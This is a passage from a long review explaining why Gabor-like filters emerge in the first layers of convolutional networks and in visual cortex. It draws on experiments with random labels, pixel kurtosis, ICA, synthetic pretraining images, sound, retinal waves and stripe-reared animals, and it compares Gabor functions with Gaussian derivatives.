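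The more convincing evidence comes from two experiments in which they changed the data. In one, they replaced the CIFAR-10 classes with artificial ones. They picked a principal component, ranked the images by how much of it their patches contained, and divided the ranking into ten equal classes, so that the labels did depend on the patches. When they used the 15th of the 27 components, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels fell to around zero. So a task can shape the first layer, but only if individual patches indicate the class.

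(This is not quite a test of the formula. The new labels depend on the square of the component, and a bright-to-dark pattern and its reverse have the same square. The labels therefore remain nearly uncorrelated with the component itself, and the linear network would hardly notice the change. The real networks responded because they are nonlinear.)

In the other experiment, they multiplied one component of every patch by a constant and left the labels unchanged. The profiles changed, and the formula still matched them after the same change to λ. True and random labels again gave similar profiles. We would expect these results if the variance of the patches controls the profile.

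### A proof from symmetry

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) had already proved a related result in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* If the labels are random and the inputs are Gaussian, the covariance matrix of the learned first-layer filters has the same principal components as the covariance matrix of the data. This result allows nonlinearities and any number of later layers.

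The argument uses symmetry. Suppose we reverse the sign of one principal component in every training image. Gaussian data have the same distribution after the reversal, and so do the random starting weights. Random labels are unrelated to the images either way. Training with both the images and the starting weights reversed would produce the same filters with that component reversed. Any set of filters is therefore as likely as the same set with that component reversed, so on average the component is uncorrelated with the others. Since this holds for every component, the covariance matrix of the filters has the same principal components as the data.

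The result holds approximately for photographs, even though they aren't Gaussian. Maennel and colleagues trained 70 networks with 5 × 5 kernels on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and pooled the filters. The leading principal components of the filters matched principal components of the image patches, or mixtures of two of them, although this isn't apparent from individual filters.

The proof does not determine how much energy the filters have along each component. Maennel and colleagues plotted this energy against the component's strength in the data and found that it generally rose and then fell. They suggested, without a formal argument, that the network learns strong components faster and that training then limits the very strongest so that they don't dominate the rest. Chowers and Weiss's formula also rises and then falls with λ, from roughly ηtλ for weak components to 1/λ for strong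 ones.

### Frequencies without shapes

None of this explains why the filters look like Gabor functions. For example, a bank might have two filters, a coarse grating of strength a and a fine grating of strength b. Replacing them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, gives filters that look quite different, but the bank's energy is still a²/2 at the coarse frequency and b²/2 at the fine one. Any rotation that mixes a bank's filters also preserves its energy at each frequency, just as any rotation of a set of whitening filters still whitens. A bank of gratings that fill the patch, a bank of round dots and a bank of Gabor patches can all have the same energy profile.

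Every filter in the linear network receives the same update, so filters that start close to zero end up nearly identical instead of forming a varied bank. The formula explains which band of frequencies a first layer prefers, but not why its filters would be local and oriented, as Gabor-like filters must also be. Since the energy profile depends only on second-order information about the filters, finding the same profile with random labels doesn't show that networks trained on random labels learn Gabor-like filters.

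### How a classifier can learn local filters

Designers of convolutional networks choose small kernels before training, so it is hard to tell how much of the filters' locality comes from training. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) uses a network whose 100 first-layer units each receive the entire image, so the design allows a filter to spread over all of it.

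Their artificial images were 28 pixels wide and came in two classes, one coarser in texture than the other. They made each image by drawing a smooth pattern from a Gaussian distribution and passing each pixel through an S-shaped function that squeezed it towards one of two values. Strong squeezing produces patches of nearly uniform light and dark with sharp edges between them. The network learned to tell the two textures apart with over 98 per cent accuracy. About half of its units developed filters that were each confined to a small area and together covered the image. The other half learned wave patterns that spread across it.

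As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt replaced the images with Gaussian ones that had exactly the same covariances and looked blurry, like the scrambled roof photograph. The network still learned the task almost as well, but every filter now spread across the image. Only the higher-order statistics differed, so they must have caused the localisation.

They also traced the cause in a single neuron. They split its learning rule into one part that depends on covariances and another that depends on the fourth-order cumulant. This cumulant is what remains of the fourth-order statistics after subtracting the part that covariances determine, and it is zero for Gaussian data. With both parts, the neuron's weights became more local as the edges in the images became sharper. Without the cumulant, the weights never became local. In the full network, errors on the sharp images and the Gaussian ones were initially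 the same and began to differ at about the time the filters localised, so the network apparently learned from the covariances first and from the edges later.

Lufkin and colleagues worked out what the higher-order statistics have to be like. They studied one neuron that replaces negative sums with zero, on the same kind of task, mostly with one-dimensional images. If Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the fine and the coarse class, the weights early in training follow

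(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(Σ₁w / √(wᵀΣ₁w)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁) w

where τ is the learning rate. Each entry of Σ₁w is a local average of the weights around one pixel, and φ acts on each entry separately. The last term mainly keeps the weights from growing too large, so the shape of the filter depends on φ. For pixels with a variance of 1 and excess kurtosis κ, φ is approximately

φ(a) ≈ √(2/π) (a − κa³/6)

If the pixels are Gaussian, κ is zero and φ multiplies by a constant, so no neighbourhood has an advantage. If every pixel is either +1 or −1, κ is −2 and the cubic term adds to the linear one. A local average of 0.5 then receives 8 per cent more than its proportional share of growth, compared with 0.3 per cent more for an average of 0.1. The largest weights therefore grow disproportionately fast, which increases their advantage, and the filter shrinks to a small area around them. If κ is positive, the cubic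 term slows the growth of the largest weights and the filter stays spread out.

So a neuron of this sort learns a local filter if the pixel values have light enough tails. Simulations by Lufkin and colleagues were consistent with this. They trained the neuron from 30 starting points at each of a range of kurtoses, and the filters were local when the excess kurtosis was negative and spread out when it was positive. In another test, the equation predicted the position of the filter's peak exactly in 26 of 28 runs. Networks with ten hidden units behaved similarly, although some filters stayed spread out when the second layer could also learn.

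The condition applies to images in which distant pixels are nearly independent. Lufkin and colleagues also proved why the neuron fails on the stretched, or elliptical, distributions described earlier. For such data, the responses of all filters have the same distribution, apart from scale. The training error then depends on the weights only through covariances, however heavy the tails are, and the neuron learns a sine wave. In one of their examples, the filter responses had infinite kurtosis, and the neuron still learned a sine wave, to within about 10 per cent.

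That result matters for photographs because Eichhorn and colleagues' two-parameter model, which makes the same kind of assumption, fitted them better than ICA did. The filters' locality must come from the ways photographs depart from that assumption.

Neither model produces Gabor-like filters. Lufkin and colleagues report that their filters are not selective for orientation or phase. In one dimension there is no orientation to select, but Ingrosso and Goldt's images were two-dimensional and full of edges, and the local filters they describe are defined only by their small area. Lufkin and colleagues suggest that adding noise might help, because noise matters in Karklin and Simoncelli's model. In 2025, *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* still described it as a challenge for future work to create artificial data from which a model could learn filters that are both local and oriented.

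### Light-tailed pixels, heavy-tailed responses

Lufkin and colleagues' condition seems to conflict only partly with the explanation from sparse coding and ICA, in which heavy tails produce the filters. The condition concerns the tails of single pixel values, whereas ICA favors filters whose responses have heavy tails.

The same image can satisfy both, for example a long row of pixels, half of them +1 and half −1, with an edge at one position in ten.

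| Quantity | Its values | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| A single pixel | +1 or −1 | −2 |
| Average of two neighbours | +1 or −1 at nine positions in ten, otherwise 0 | −1.9 |
| Difference between two neighbours | 0 at nine positions in ten, otherwise +2 or −2 | 7 |

The pixel values have the lightest possible tails, but the edge filter in the last row gives heavy-tailed responses, as an edge filter does on the roof photograph.

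The rest of the contradiction is real. The small networks learn something closer to the second row of the table, a local average whose responses have much lighter tails than a Gaussian. Ingrosso and Goldt found that the excess kurtosis of the filters' responses started near zero and fell as the filters became local. Lufkin and colleagues point out that ICA's objective, by contrast, rewards departures from a Gaussian in either direction. When they ran a standard ICA algorithm on artificial data with a pixel kurtosis of 7.66, well above zero, it learned local filters where their own networks could not.

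The difference is clearer with whitened photographs. Their pixels are, in effect, the responses of Bell and Sejnowski's dot-like whitening filters. These responses have heavy tails and so fail the condition, yet ICA and Brito and Gerstner's single neurons learned Gabor-like filters from whitened photographs.

Large classifiers resemble ICA more than they resemble the small networks. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* follows AlexNet and two later classifiers through training. In all three, the excess kurtosis of the first layer's responses is close to zero at the start, rises sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and then levels off. In AlexNet, rough Gabor filters appear during the rise and become sharper over the rest of training.

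The timing is suggestive, but some of the rise in kurtosis would occur even if the network were only moving towards whitening. Random filters applied to raw photographs respond mostly to the overall brightness of a patch. Once training shifts the energy towards middle frequencies, responses depend less on brightness, and Eichhorn and colleagues found that even random whitening filters have heavy-tailed responses to photographs. Comparing the trained filters with a random rotation of the same bank would separate the effect of whitening from any other cause of the rise, since both banks have the same energy profile.

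Gradient descent must also find a heavy-tailed direction quickly enough. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* analyses a synthetic problem in which one non-Gaussian direction is hidden among d dimensions. A random starting filter overlaps it by only about 1/√d, and the objective depends on the fourth power of the overlap, so the gradient is close to zero at first. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of d³ samples to start making progress, and FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs on the order of d⁴.

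For the 363 weights of an AlexNet filter, d³ is about 48 million, far fewer than the billions of overlapping patches in ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. Photographs also seem to be easier than the synthetic problem. FastICA made progress with only 2d² ImageNet patches, probably because their non-Gaussian directions are so pronounced.

In large classifiers, then, gradient descent probably first settles which frequencies the filters cover, and edges then push the filters towards the same heavy-tailed directions that ICA finds. The update to a first-layer filter is the input patch multiplied by an error signal and by the slope of the nonlinearity. This update resembles the Hebbian rule that Brito and Gerstner studied. The important difference is the error signal, which depends on the label and on every later layer. A proof of this account would have to show that the error signal favours heavy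 tails on average, and these works don't contain one.

### Are the filters any use?

Deep VGGs classified CIFAR-10 equally well with a random first layer, which suggests that good first-layer filters hardly matter. Other studies have found benefits from building Gabor filters into a network, but mostly in something other than ordinary accuracy.

Pérez and colleagues tested their networks with Gabor layers against adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image, calculated to make a network misclassify it. Training could adjust all the Gabor filters' parameters except orientation. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under attacks that change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

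| Network and dataset | Unaltered images: standard | Unaltered images: Gabor | Under attack: standard | Under attack: Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, SVHN | 96.5% | 96.2% | 5.8% | 14.6% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 91.4% | 23.6% | 30.1% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 67.5% | 64.5% | 18.5% | 25.8% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.5% | 45.2% | 4.8% | 7.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.7% | 76.9% | 2.4% | 2.9% |

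The gains under attack are as large as 9 percentage points, usually with a small loss on unaltered images, but even the best network with Gabor layers misclassified most of the attacked images. Pérez and colleagues attribute the gains to the Gabor layers amplifying their input less, so that a small change to the image stays small. That is plausible, but unlike standard layers, theirs also filter each input channel separately and apply a nonlinearity before mixing the results. Unconstrained filters in the same arrangement might also have improved accuracy under attack.

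Morita and Okuno (2026) tested truly fixed Gabor banks in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*. They photographed ten objects from four distances, trained networks on the pictures from one distance, and tested them on the other three. Some networks received the raw images, and others received the output of Gabor filters at four orientations. With the best bank, which used two scales, AlexNet's average accuracy rose from 61.9 to 68.6 per cent. ResNet18's average rose from 92.1 to 94.4 per cent, and that of MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices, rose from 87.4 to 88.9, but Morita and Okuno don't count these two differences as significant. A bank with a single scale and phase lowered ResNet18's average to 88.2 per cent.

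Each network had only about 2,100 training images, all taken in a darkroom, so the results are weak evidence about large datasets. But the pattern does fit the frozen-layer experiment. The deeper network gained less from good filters, as expected if its later layers can make up for poor filters. Morita and Okuno also trained linear classifiers on the output of each block of ResNet18, and accuracy peaked at an earlier block when the network had Gabor filters in front.

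Some of the benefit may not require Gabor filters. Maennel and colleagues trained networks on randomly labelled images and then retrained them on other images with real labels. Retraining was often faster than starting from scratch, even after they rescaled the weights to their original size. In a small network with one convolutional layer, they then replaced the learned filters with new ones drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix. The new filters matched the old ones only in their energy profile, yet retraining was almost exactly as fast. The kernels were 3 × 3, too small to have much shape, so the result might differ for larger kernels.

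Gabor filters therefore seem modestly useful when a network is shallow, training data are scarce, or someone is tampering with the images. But these benefits can't be why ordinary classifiers learn the filters. Gradient descent responds only to errors on the training images, so it can't favour a filter for resisting attacks that never occur in training or for recognising objects at distances the network has never seen. Evolution can select for such benefits, because an animal that fails to recognise a predator at an unfamiliar distance may die before it reproduces. These benefits could be part of the reason the visual cortex has Gabor-like cells, even if they explain very little about the filters in AlexNet.

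## What happens when the input is not natural images?

If the statistics of photographs produce Gabor-like filters, input that lacks the relevant statistics should produce different filters. Scrambling the labels left a network's energy profile almost unchanged, while replacing sharp-edged images with Gaussian ones stopped its filters from becoming local. Researchers have also trained networks on fractals, medical scans and speech, and reared kittens among stripes. Most of the network studies aimed to build good classifiers without photographs, so few examined the first layer closely.

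### Fractals and structured noise

In *Pre-training without Natural Images*, Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021) generated a million images from formulas. Each of their 1,000 classes is defined by a random set of two to eight affine transformations (combinations of turning, stretching and shifting). To draw an image, the computer starts from a point, applies one of the transformations at random, marks where the point lands, and repeats many thousands of times. The marks form a fractal, and small changes to the numbers in the transformations give other members of the same class. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to tell the classes apart, then continued training it on photographs.

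A ResNet-50 pretrained on fractal images reached 93.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.6 without pretraining and 96.8 after pretraining on ImageNet. Its first-layer filters looked plainly different from those learned from photographs. The kernels in that layer are 7 × 7, which is large enough for stripes to form. We'd expect this difference if the training images shape the filters. But Kataoka and colleagues compared the filters by eye and fitted no Gabor functions, so it is unclear whether the filters learned from fractals are a different mix of Gabor-like filters or something else.

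The fractal filters may also be slightly worse for photographs. Freezing them while retraining the other layers lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Yosinski and colleagues found no loss when they moved a first layer between two halves of ImageNet, but a fair comparison would require freezing a first layer trained on photographs and retraining the other layers in the same way.

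In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) chose the statistics of their images more deliberately. One generator, the dead leaves model, drops simple shapes of random size onto a canvas until they cover it. Later shapes hide parts of earlier ones, so every edge comes from occlusion. Another generator starts from noise and adjusts it until its spectrum, its colours and the heavy tails of its filter responses resemble those of photographs. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on each generator's images, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its output to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

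| Pretraining images | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% |
| Photographs of places | 55.6% |
| Output of an untrained image generator with oriented filters | 38.1% |
| Noise with photograph-like spectrum, colours and heavy tails | 35.3% |
| Kataoka and colleagues' fractals | 23.9% |
| Dead leaves (circles, triangles and rectangles) | 20.0% |
| None (random weights) | 4.4% |

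These accuracies depend on all the layers, so they don't show how well each kind of image trains edge filters. The dead leaves have the cleanest edges in the table but come last among the pretrained networks. In *Shaping Useful Noise*, Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026) pretrained small vision transformers on nine synthetic datasets. Pure Gaussian noise gave 20.3 per cent on ImageNet and fractals gave 23.9, although the noise contains nothing for an edge filter to detect. The best predictor of accuracy was whether a dataset had the same spread of simple and complicated images as ImageNet, measured with a model of how probable each image is. This spread is a property of whole scenes and has little to do with small patches.

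Pretraining can also work with far fewer images. *Scaling Backwards* (2024) reports that 1,000 fractal images can pretrain a network about as well as the original million. This is unsurprising for first layers, since Bell and Sejnowski learned 144 filters from only four photographs.

Baradad and colleagues found that when all the dead leaves were upright squares, the network's features responded only to vertical and horizontal structure. This suggests that a network trained on only two orientations learns only those two. But these features were in the third and fifth layers, so the finding doesn't directly show what the first layer learned.

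### Medical scans and a billion small filters

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, collected more than 1.4 billion filters from 647 networks trained on 71 datasets, including photographs, medical scans, seismic surveys and fractals. They rescaled each filter by its largest weight, described it by its principal components, and compared the distributions between groups of networks. The distributions were similar for most kinds of image, but medical images were a clear exception and fractals a milder one.

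This is weak evidence against the idea that images determine filters, because the collection contains only 3 × 3 kernels. It leaves out the large first-layer kernels of AlexNet and the standard ImageNet ResNets, which are the ones wide enough for a Gabor patch. Most of its filters also come from deeper layers, which take the output of other filters as input.

The medical exception mostly disappeared on closer inspection. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?*, traced it to one unusual network design, in which some layers had learned filters with only two distinct weights. Networks of standard design learned much the same filters from scans as from other pictures. This may be because medical scans contain many boundaries between tissues, and so resemble photographs in the statistics that matter for small filters despite their different subjects.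 Seismic data gave strikingly different filters in one design, but that comparison included very few networks.

### Event cameras

Kihara and colleagues used an event camera to train a teacher network, then trained a student network to imitate it. The student has smooth, Gabor-like filters, but its input was the original ImageNet photographs. Only the teacher received event data, which was recorded from those photographs on a monitor. The smooth filters are therefore not clear evidence that new input produces new filters.

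The power of the recordings falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f^1.48, compared with 1/f^2.46 for the photographs, so fine detail makes up more of the signal. But this difference could affect the student only through the teacher's outputs. If the teacher caused the change, the error signal can affect the style of first-layer filters even when the images stay the same.

For now, the experiment by Kihara and colleagues is weak evidence about what an edge-like signal does to a first layer, because differences in image processing might also explain the smooth filters. These filters appeared mainly in a student network that learned from the teacher alone. Its neighbouring weights had a correlation of 0.575, against 0.391 in the ordinary network and 0.398 in a student that also learned from the correct labels. Only the first student received all its photographs after simple resizing and cropping.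 The ordinary network's photographs went through random distortions, and some had blocks missing, which alters their statistics. Kihara and colleagues argue that the gentler processing is unlikely to explain the smoothness, but they did not test this with a control experiment. The student with the smooth filters was also much less accurate, at 53.5 per cent.

### Sound

In 2002 Michael Lewicki made a more drastic change of input by applying ICA to short stretches of recorded sound, using the raw waveform instead of the time-and-frequency grids of Brito and Gerstner. Environmental noises such as cracking twigs gave brief filters, each tuned to a band of frequencies, with wider bands at higher frequencies. Animal calls, which hold a pitch for longer, gave long filters with narrow bands, closer to the sine waves of a Fourier transform. Speech gave intermediate filters, as did a mixture of the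 other two kinds of sound, and these matched the tuning of auditory nerve fibres well. This is an unusually clean test of how the input affects the filters, because the algorithm stayed the same while the sounds changed.

Engineers model the filters of the ear with gammatone functions. A gammatone is a tone under an envelope that rises quickly and dies away slowly:

g(t) = tⁿ⁻¹ exp(−2πbt) cos(2πft + φ)

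Here f is the tone's frequency, b sets the bandwidth, and n is usually 4. If the envelope were a symmetrical Gaussian, this would be Gabor's original function of time.

Speech recognisers can learn similar filters without any statistical objective. In *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025) trained a recogniser on 960 hours of audiobooks. Its first-layer filters covered 16 milliseconds of sound and started as random numbers. They became band-pass and had characteristics similar to those of a bank of gammatones. Recognisers that started from gammatones did no better on the test recordings.

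The match shows that a network trained only to transcribe speech divides sound into frequency bands, much as a classifier's first layer divides images. It doesn't show that the learned filters have a gammatone's quick rise and slow decay. The comparison uses frequency responses, which give the strength of each frequency in a filter but not its timing, so a gammatone played backwards would match equally well.

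### Before the eyes open

The orientation-selective cells that many mammals have before their eyes open are a more direct problem for any explanation based on natural images. Visual experience later sharpens their tuning. According to *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map*, cortical selectivity can form without visual experience, but blocking spontaneous activity as well as visual activity disrupts the adult arrangement of preferred orientations. (The same paper reports that orientation selectivity in the retina develops largely without either.)

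Some of that spontaneous activity consists of retinal waves. Before the eyes work, cells in the retina fire in bursts that trigger their neighbours, and patches of activity spread across the retina and die out. Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008) proposed in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns* that the cortex learns from these patches with the same method it later applies to scenes.

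To test whether this could work, Albert and colleagues generated artificial patterns of activity on a grid. A fraction of the cells can become active, and each of those does so once enough of its neighbours are active. If the fraction is too low, activity soon dies out, and if it is too high, activity fills the grid. Near the threshold between the two, activity forms irregular blobs of all sizes. They partly whitened the images and applied ICA to patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The filters were localised, oriented and band-pass, and Gabor functions described them adequately. Images from a more realistic simulation of retinal waves also produced such filters.

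In the control experiments, white noise, which has no correlations of any order, produced no structured filters. Neither did noise with the spectrum of photographs but no higher-order structure. Unlike the blobs, neither kind of noise has edges.

It is unclear whether this happens in animals. In the realistic simulation, Albert and colleagues converted pictures of how far each wave had spread to black and white, which guarantees a sharper boundary than a real wave may have. They also note that retinal waves and activity in V1 hardly overlap in time in ferrets. Activity in the thalamus, the relay between retina and cortex, continues later, and *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* (Behpour, Field and Albert, 2021) extends the proposal to spontaneous patterns there and in V1. The original experiment is best taken as proof that a simple, innate process can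 generate suitable training images.

### Linsker's model

In 1986 Ralph Linsker published a model that develops oriented cells even from completely uncorrelated noise. Such noise produced no oriented filters in the ICA experiment, and the results differ because of how Linsker's model is wired.

Davey, Grayden and Burkitt (2022), in *Emergence of radial orientation selectivity*, set out the first steps mathematically. The cells of layer A fire at random, independently of one another. Each cell in layer B receives input from many A cells, mostly those directly beneath it, with the density of connections falling off as a Gaussian. Two neighbouring B cells therefore share many of their inputs and tend to fire together. If σ is the radius of the wiring, their correlation at distance d is

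Q(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

That gives a correlation of 0.61 for cells one radius apart and 0.14 for cells two radii apart. The overlapping connections have turned uncorrelated noise into a smoothly correlated pattern.

The connections learn by a Hebbian rule. For a cell with N inputs, the weight of input i changes as

Δwᵢ ∝ k₁ + (1/N) Σⱼ (Qᵢⱼ + k₂) wⱼ

where Qᵢⱼ is the correlation between inputs i and j. An input gains weight if it tends to fire together with other inputs that already have large weights. The constants k₁ and k₂ control the average weight, and each weight has an upper and a lower limit.

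For the connections from layer A to layer B, Linsker chose constants that drive the weights to their upper limit, so each B cell adds up the noise beneath it. From B to C, the constants hold the average weight fixed, so some weights can grow only if others shrink. Inputs in the middle fire together with the most neighbours, so their weights rise to the upper limit while those of the outer inputs fall to the lower limit. This produces a centre-surround cell with no preferred orientation.

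Oriented cells need more layers. Two centre-surround cells tend to have opposite responses when the centre of one overlaps the surround of the other, so the correlation between cells is positive at short distances and negative further out. A cell receiving this input responds most strongly when its weights form alternating positive and negative bands, spaced to match the change of sign. The bands fade towards the edge because the wiring is Gaussian. All angles work equally well, so the random starting weights determine each cell's orientation.

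The stripes in Linsker's cells therefore come from pairwise correlations, and their localization comes from the wiring. PCA has no such wiring, so its gratings are not localized. The signals do not need heavy tails, and summing many independent inputs makes them nearly Gaussian anyway.

So Linsker's model refutes the claim that a visual system must receive images to develop oriented cells, but it doesn't refute the explanation of the filters in AlexNet or ICA. In Linsker's model, the wiring of earlier layers creates the correlations. The filters in AlexNet and ICA act directly on pixels, so the correlations must already be in the input, as they are in photographs. These filters would have nothing to learn from uncorrelated noise.

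Orientation selectivity can arise even without learning. *Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex* describes a simulation in which cortical cells receive input from randomly chosen cells in the thalamus. A few randomly placed inputs rarely form a perfect circle, so the cell responds better to some angles than to others. This effect weakens as the number of inputs grows, but strong excitation and inhibition that nearly cancel can preserve it. The resulting lopsided receptive field is far from a clean Gabor patch, but learning would only have to improve the selectivity already present.

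### Animals reared among stripes

These developmental models explain how oriented cells could appear before birth, but they don't predict that later experience will change them. To test whether it does, experimenters have reared kittens and mice in striped chambers or with goggles, so that the animals saw almost nothing but lines at one angle.

Some early experiments found no cells tuned to the missing orientations, while others found a normal distribution of preferred orientations. Most later studies agree that the experienced orientation becomes over-represented. *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex* distinguishes two ways this could happen: instruction, in which cells change their preferred orientation, and selection, in which cells tuned to missing orientations stop responding properly. Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper found a strong bias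 towards the experienced orientation and favoured instruction. Michael Stryker and colleagues later found many unselective or unresponsive cells clustered along the electrode's path, among cells whose preferred orientations still changed in the normal orderly way. These clusters look like places where cells were once tuned to the missing orientations, which suggests selection.

The dispute matters because, under selection, inheritance and early development would determine the filters' shapes, and experience would only remove some of the filters. The dispute was hard to settle with electrodes. Suppose 100 cells are divided equally among four orientations, and the animal sees only vertical lines.

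| | Cells preferring vertical | Cells preferring other angles | Unresponsive | Share preferring vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25 | 75 | 0 | 25% |
| After selection | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| After instruction | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

An experimenter who records only responsive cells finds the same share of vertical cells either way. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires counting the vertical cells in a given piece of cortex.

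Imaging made it possible to count the cells that prefer each orientation. Yoshida, Ozawa and Tanaka (2012) let young mice see only vertical structure for a week in *Sensitivity Profile for Orientation Selectivity in the Visual Cortex of Goggle-Reared Mice*. The density of cells preferring vertical rose and that of cells preferring other angles fell, which they interpret as cells changing their preferences. An imaging study in cats, cited in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, found that the area of cortex devoted to the experienced orientation grew by roughly 60 per cent. Selection alone would not enlarge that area unless silent cells had become responsive.

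Both processes probably occur. According to *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals*, the cells most likely to switch in goggle-reared kittens were those already tuned close to the experienced orientation. This fits any Hebbian rule, since a cell learns mainly from stimuli that drive it, and a vertical line still drives a cell tuned 20 degrees away but hardly drives one tuned to horizontal. Experience can also change the shape of a receptive field. The kittens' cells for the experienced orientation became more sharply tuned, partly because their receptive fields had grown longer.

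Experience only partly overwrites the orientation tuning that animals have already developed. *Development and Reorganization of Orientation Representation in the Cat Visual Cortex* describes a simulation in which exposure early in the sensitive period shifted most cells towards the experienced angle. Later exposure left some cells with two preferred angles, the old and the new, and by the end of the period their original tuning tended to return. Striped rearing also seems to affect the upper layers of the cortex more than the deeper ones. Because of their earlier development, animals exposed only to vertical lines keep some horizontal filters, which a sparse-coding algorithm that started from random weights would have no basis for learning from the same input.

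### Which property of the input matters?

ICA also learns Gabor-like filters from simulated waves of retinal activity, so photographs of nature are clearly unnecessary. Occlusion is unnecessary too. It causes most of the sharp edges in photographs, but the edge of a retinal wave is just where the activity stopped spreading. Sounds add together without hiding one another, and they still produce local, band-pass filters.

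A much broader possibility is that any signal produces Gabor-like filters if it has local, non-Gaussian structure and its statistics are the same at every position. This is enough to explain the results for sound, where filters have no orientation, but it is too broad for images. Olshausen and Field's test images of scattered single pixels meet the description, yet sparse coding recovered single pixels from them. Ingrosso and Goldt's sharp-edged textures also meet it, and their network learned local filters that were not reported as oriented.

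When a single layer learns directly from pixels, contours are the best candidate for what the input must contain to produce Gabor-like filters. Contours are boundaries that are abrupt in one direction and extended in the other. They must be rare enough that most patches contain few of them, so that a matching filter has heavy-tailed responses. On this account, the filters cover the whole patch because the input has similar statistics at every position, and they cover all orientations because contours occur at many angles. The upright squares and the striped chambers both restricted those angles, and both narrowed the resulting range of orientations. Ingrosso and Goldt's network suggests that contours in the input aren't sufficient, because the learning rule must also favour heavy-tailed responses.

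The evidence for this comes mainly from ICA and sparse coding. A more direct test for classifiers would be to train networks with AlexNet's large kernels on dead-leaves images, on blobs like those of Albert and colleagues, and on contour-free noise with the same spectrum. The test would then fit Gabor functions to every first-layer filter.

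## Is "Gabor filter" the right description of what recurs?

The Gabor function is the best known of many functions that are localised, oriented and band-pass. The main alternatives are derivatives of a Gaussian and differences of Gaussians. Anyone who claims that the recurring filters form a kind has to say what they share, and that depends partly on which function describes them. For a typical simple cell, a Gabor function and a Gaussian derivative are almost impossible to tell apart. The choice matters more for less typical filters, where it determines whether round spots belong with the striped filters.

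### The other two formulas

Both alternatives start from a Gaussian bump whose weights sum to 1:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) / 2πσ²

Its first and second derivatives in the x direction are

gₓ = −(x/σ²) g and gₓₓ = (x²/σ⁴ − 1/σ²) g

The first derivative has a light and a dark region side by side, so it matches an edge. The second, with its sign reversed, is a bright bar between two dark flanks. Each further derivative adds a stripe. *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* gives the general form, in which the bump can be longer in one direction than the other and the derivative can be taken at any angle.

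A difference of Gaussians is a narrow bump minus a wider one. If the two widths are close, the result is nearly proportional to −(gₓₓ + g_yy), the negative sum of a Gaussian's second derivatives in two perpendicular directions. This filter is a round spot with an opposing surround, like the receptive fields of cells in the retina. It isn't Gabor-like because it has no orientation.

Richard Young proposed Gaussian derivatives as a model of visual cells in 1987. The case for them comes from scale-space theory, which describes how a vision system should represent an image at coarser and finer scales. In *Normative theory of visual receptive fields*, Lindeberg (2017) derives them from a set of requirements. Early processing should be linear and the same at every position. Going from a fine scale to a coarser one should always be the same kind of operation. Moving closer to a surface or viewing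 it from another angle should change the responses in a correspondingly simple way. Smoothing should never make a local maximum brighter or a local minimum darker. These requirements lead to Gaussian smoothing, and the derivatives follow because differentiating a smoothed image is the same as smoothing its derivative.

This argument doesn't depend on photographs or learning, which makes it an unusual rival to the explanation from image statistics. But like Gabor's uncertainty bound, it only describes what a well-designed system would do. Nothing in AlexNet's training requires these properties, except that convolution treats every position alike.

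### How close is a derivative to a Gabor function?

An odd Gabor function is a sine wave multiplied by a Gaussian envelope. Near the centre, sin(2πfx) is almost exactly 2πfx, so if the wavelength is long compared with the envelope, the whole filter is nearly proportional to x times a Gaussian. This is the first derivative of a Gaussian, apart from its sign and strength, and the match can be made as close as one likes by lengthening the wavelength relative to the envelope.

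The table gives the correlation between a Gabor function and its best-matching derivative, with the derivative's widths free to vary. As in Ringach's plot, nx is the envelope's width across the stripes, measured in cycles.

| nx | Odd Gabor and first derivative | Even Gabor and second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
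| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Ringach's median macaque cell was 0.43 from the origin of his plot, which gives an nx of about 0.3 if the envelope is round. At that nx, a Gabor function and a Gaussian derivative differ by only 2 or 3 per cent of the filter's squared weights, so a good Gabor fit is evidence against a Gaussian derivative only when the cell has many stripes.

*Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* reports three objections that David Stork and Hugh Wilson raised to the Gabor function. Only complex-valued Gabor functions reach the minimum uncertainty, and a single receptive field can't be complex-valued. Stork and Wilson argue that the real-valued functions that reach it are Gaussian derivatives, and that in many cases other functions, including Gaussian derivatives, fit the measurements better. The table shows why any such advantage is likely to be small for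 cells with few stripes.

### Measurements that could separate them

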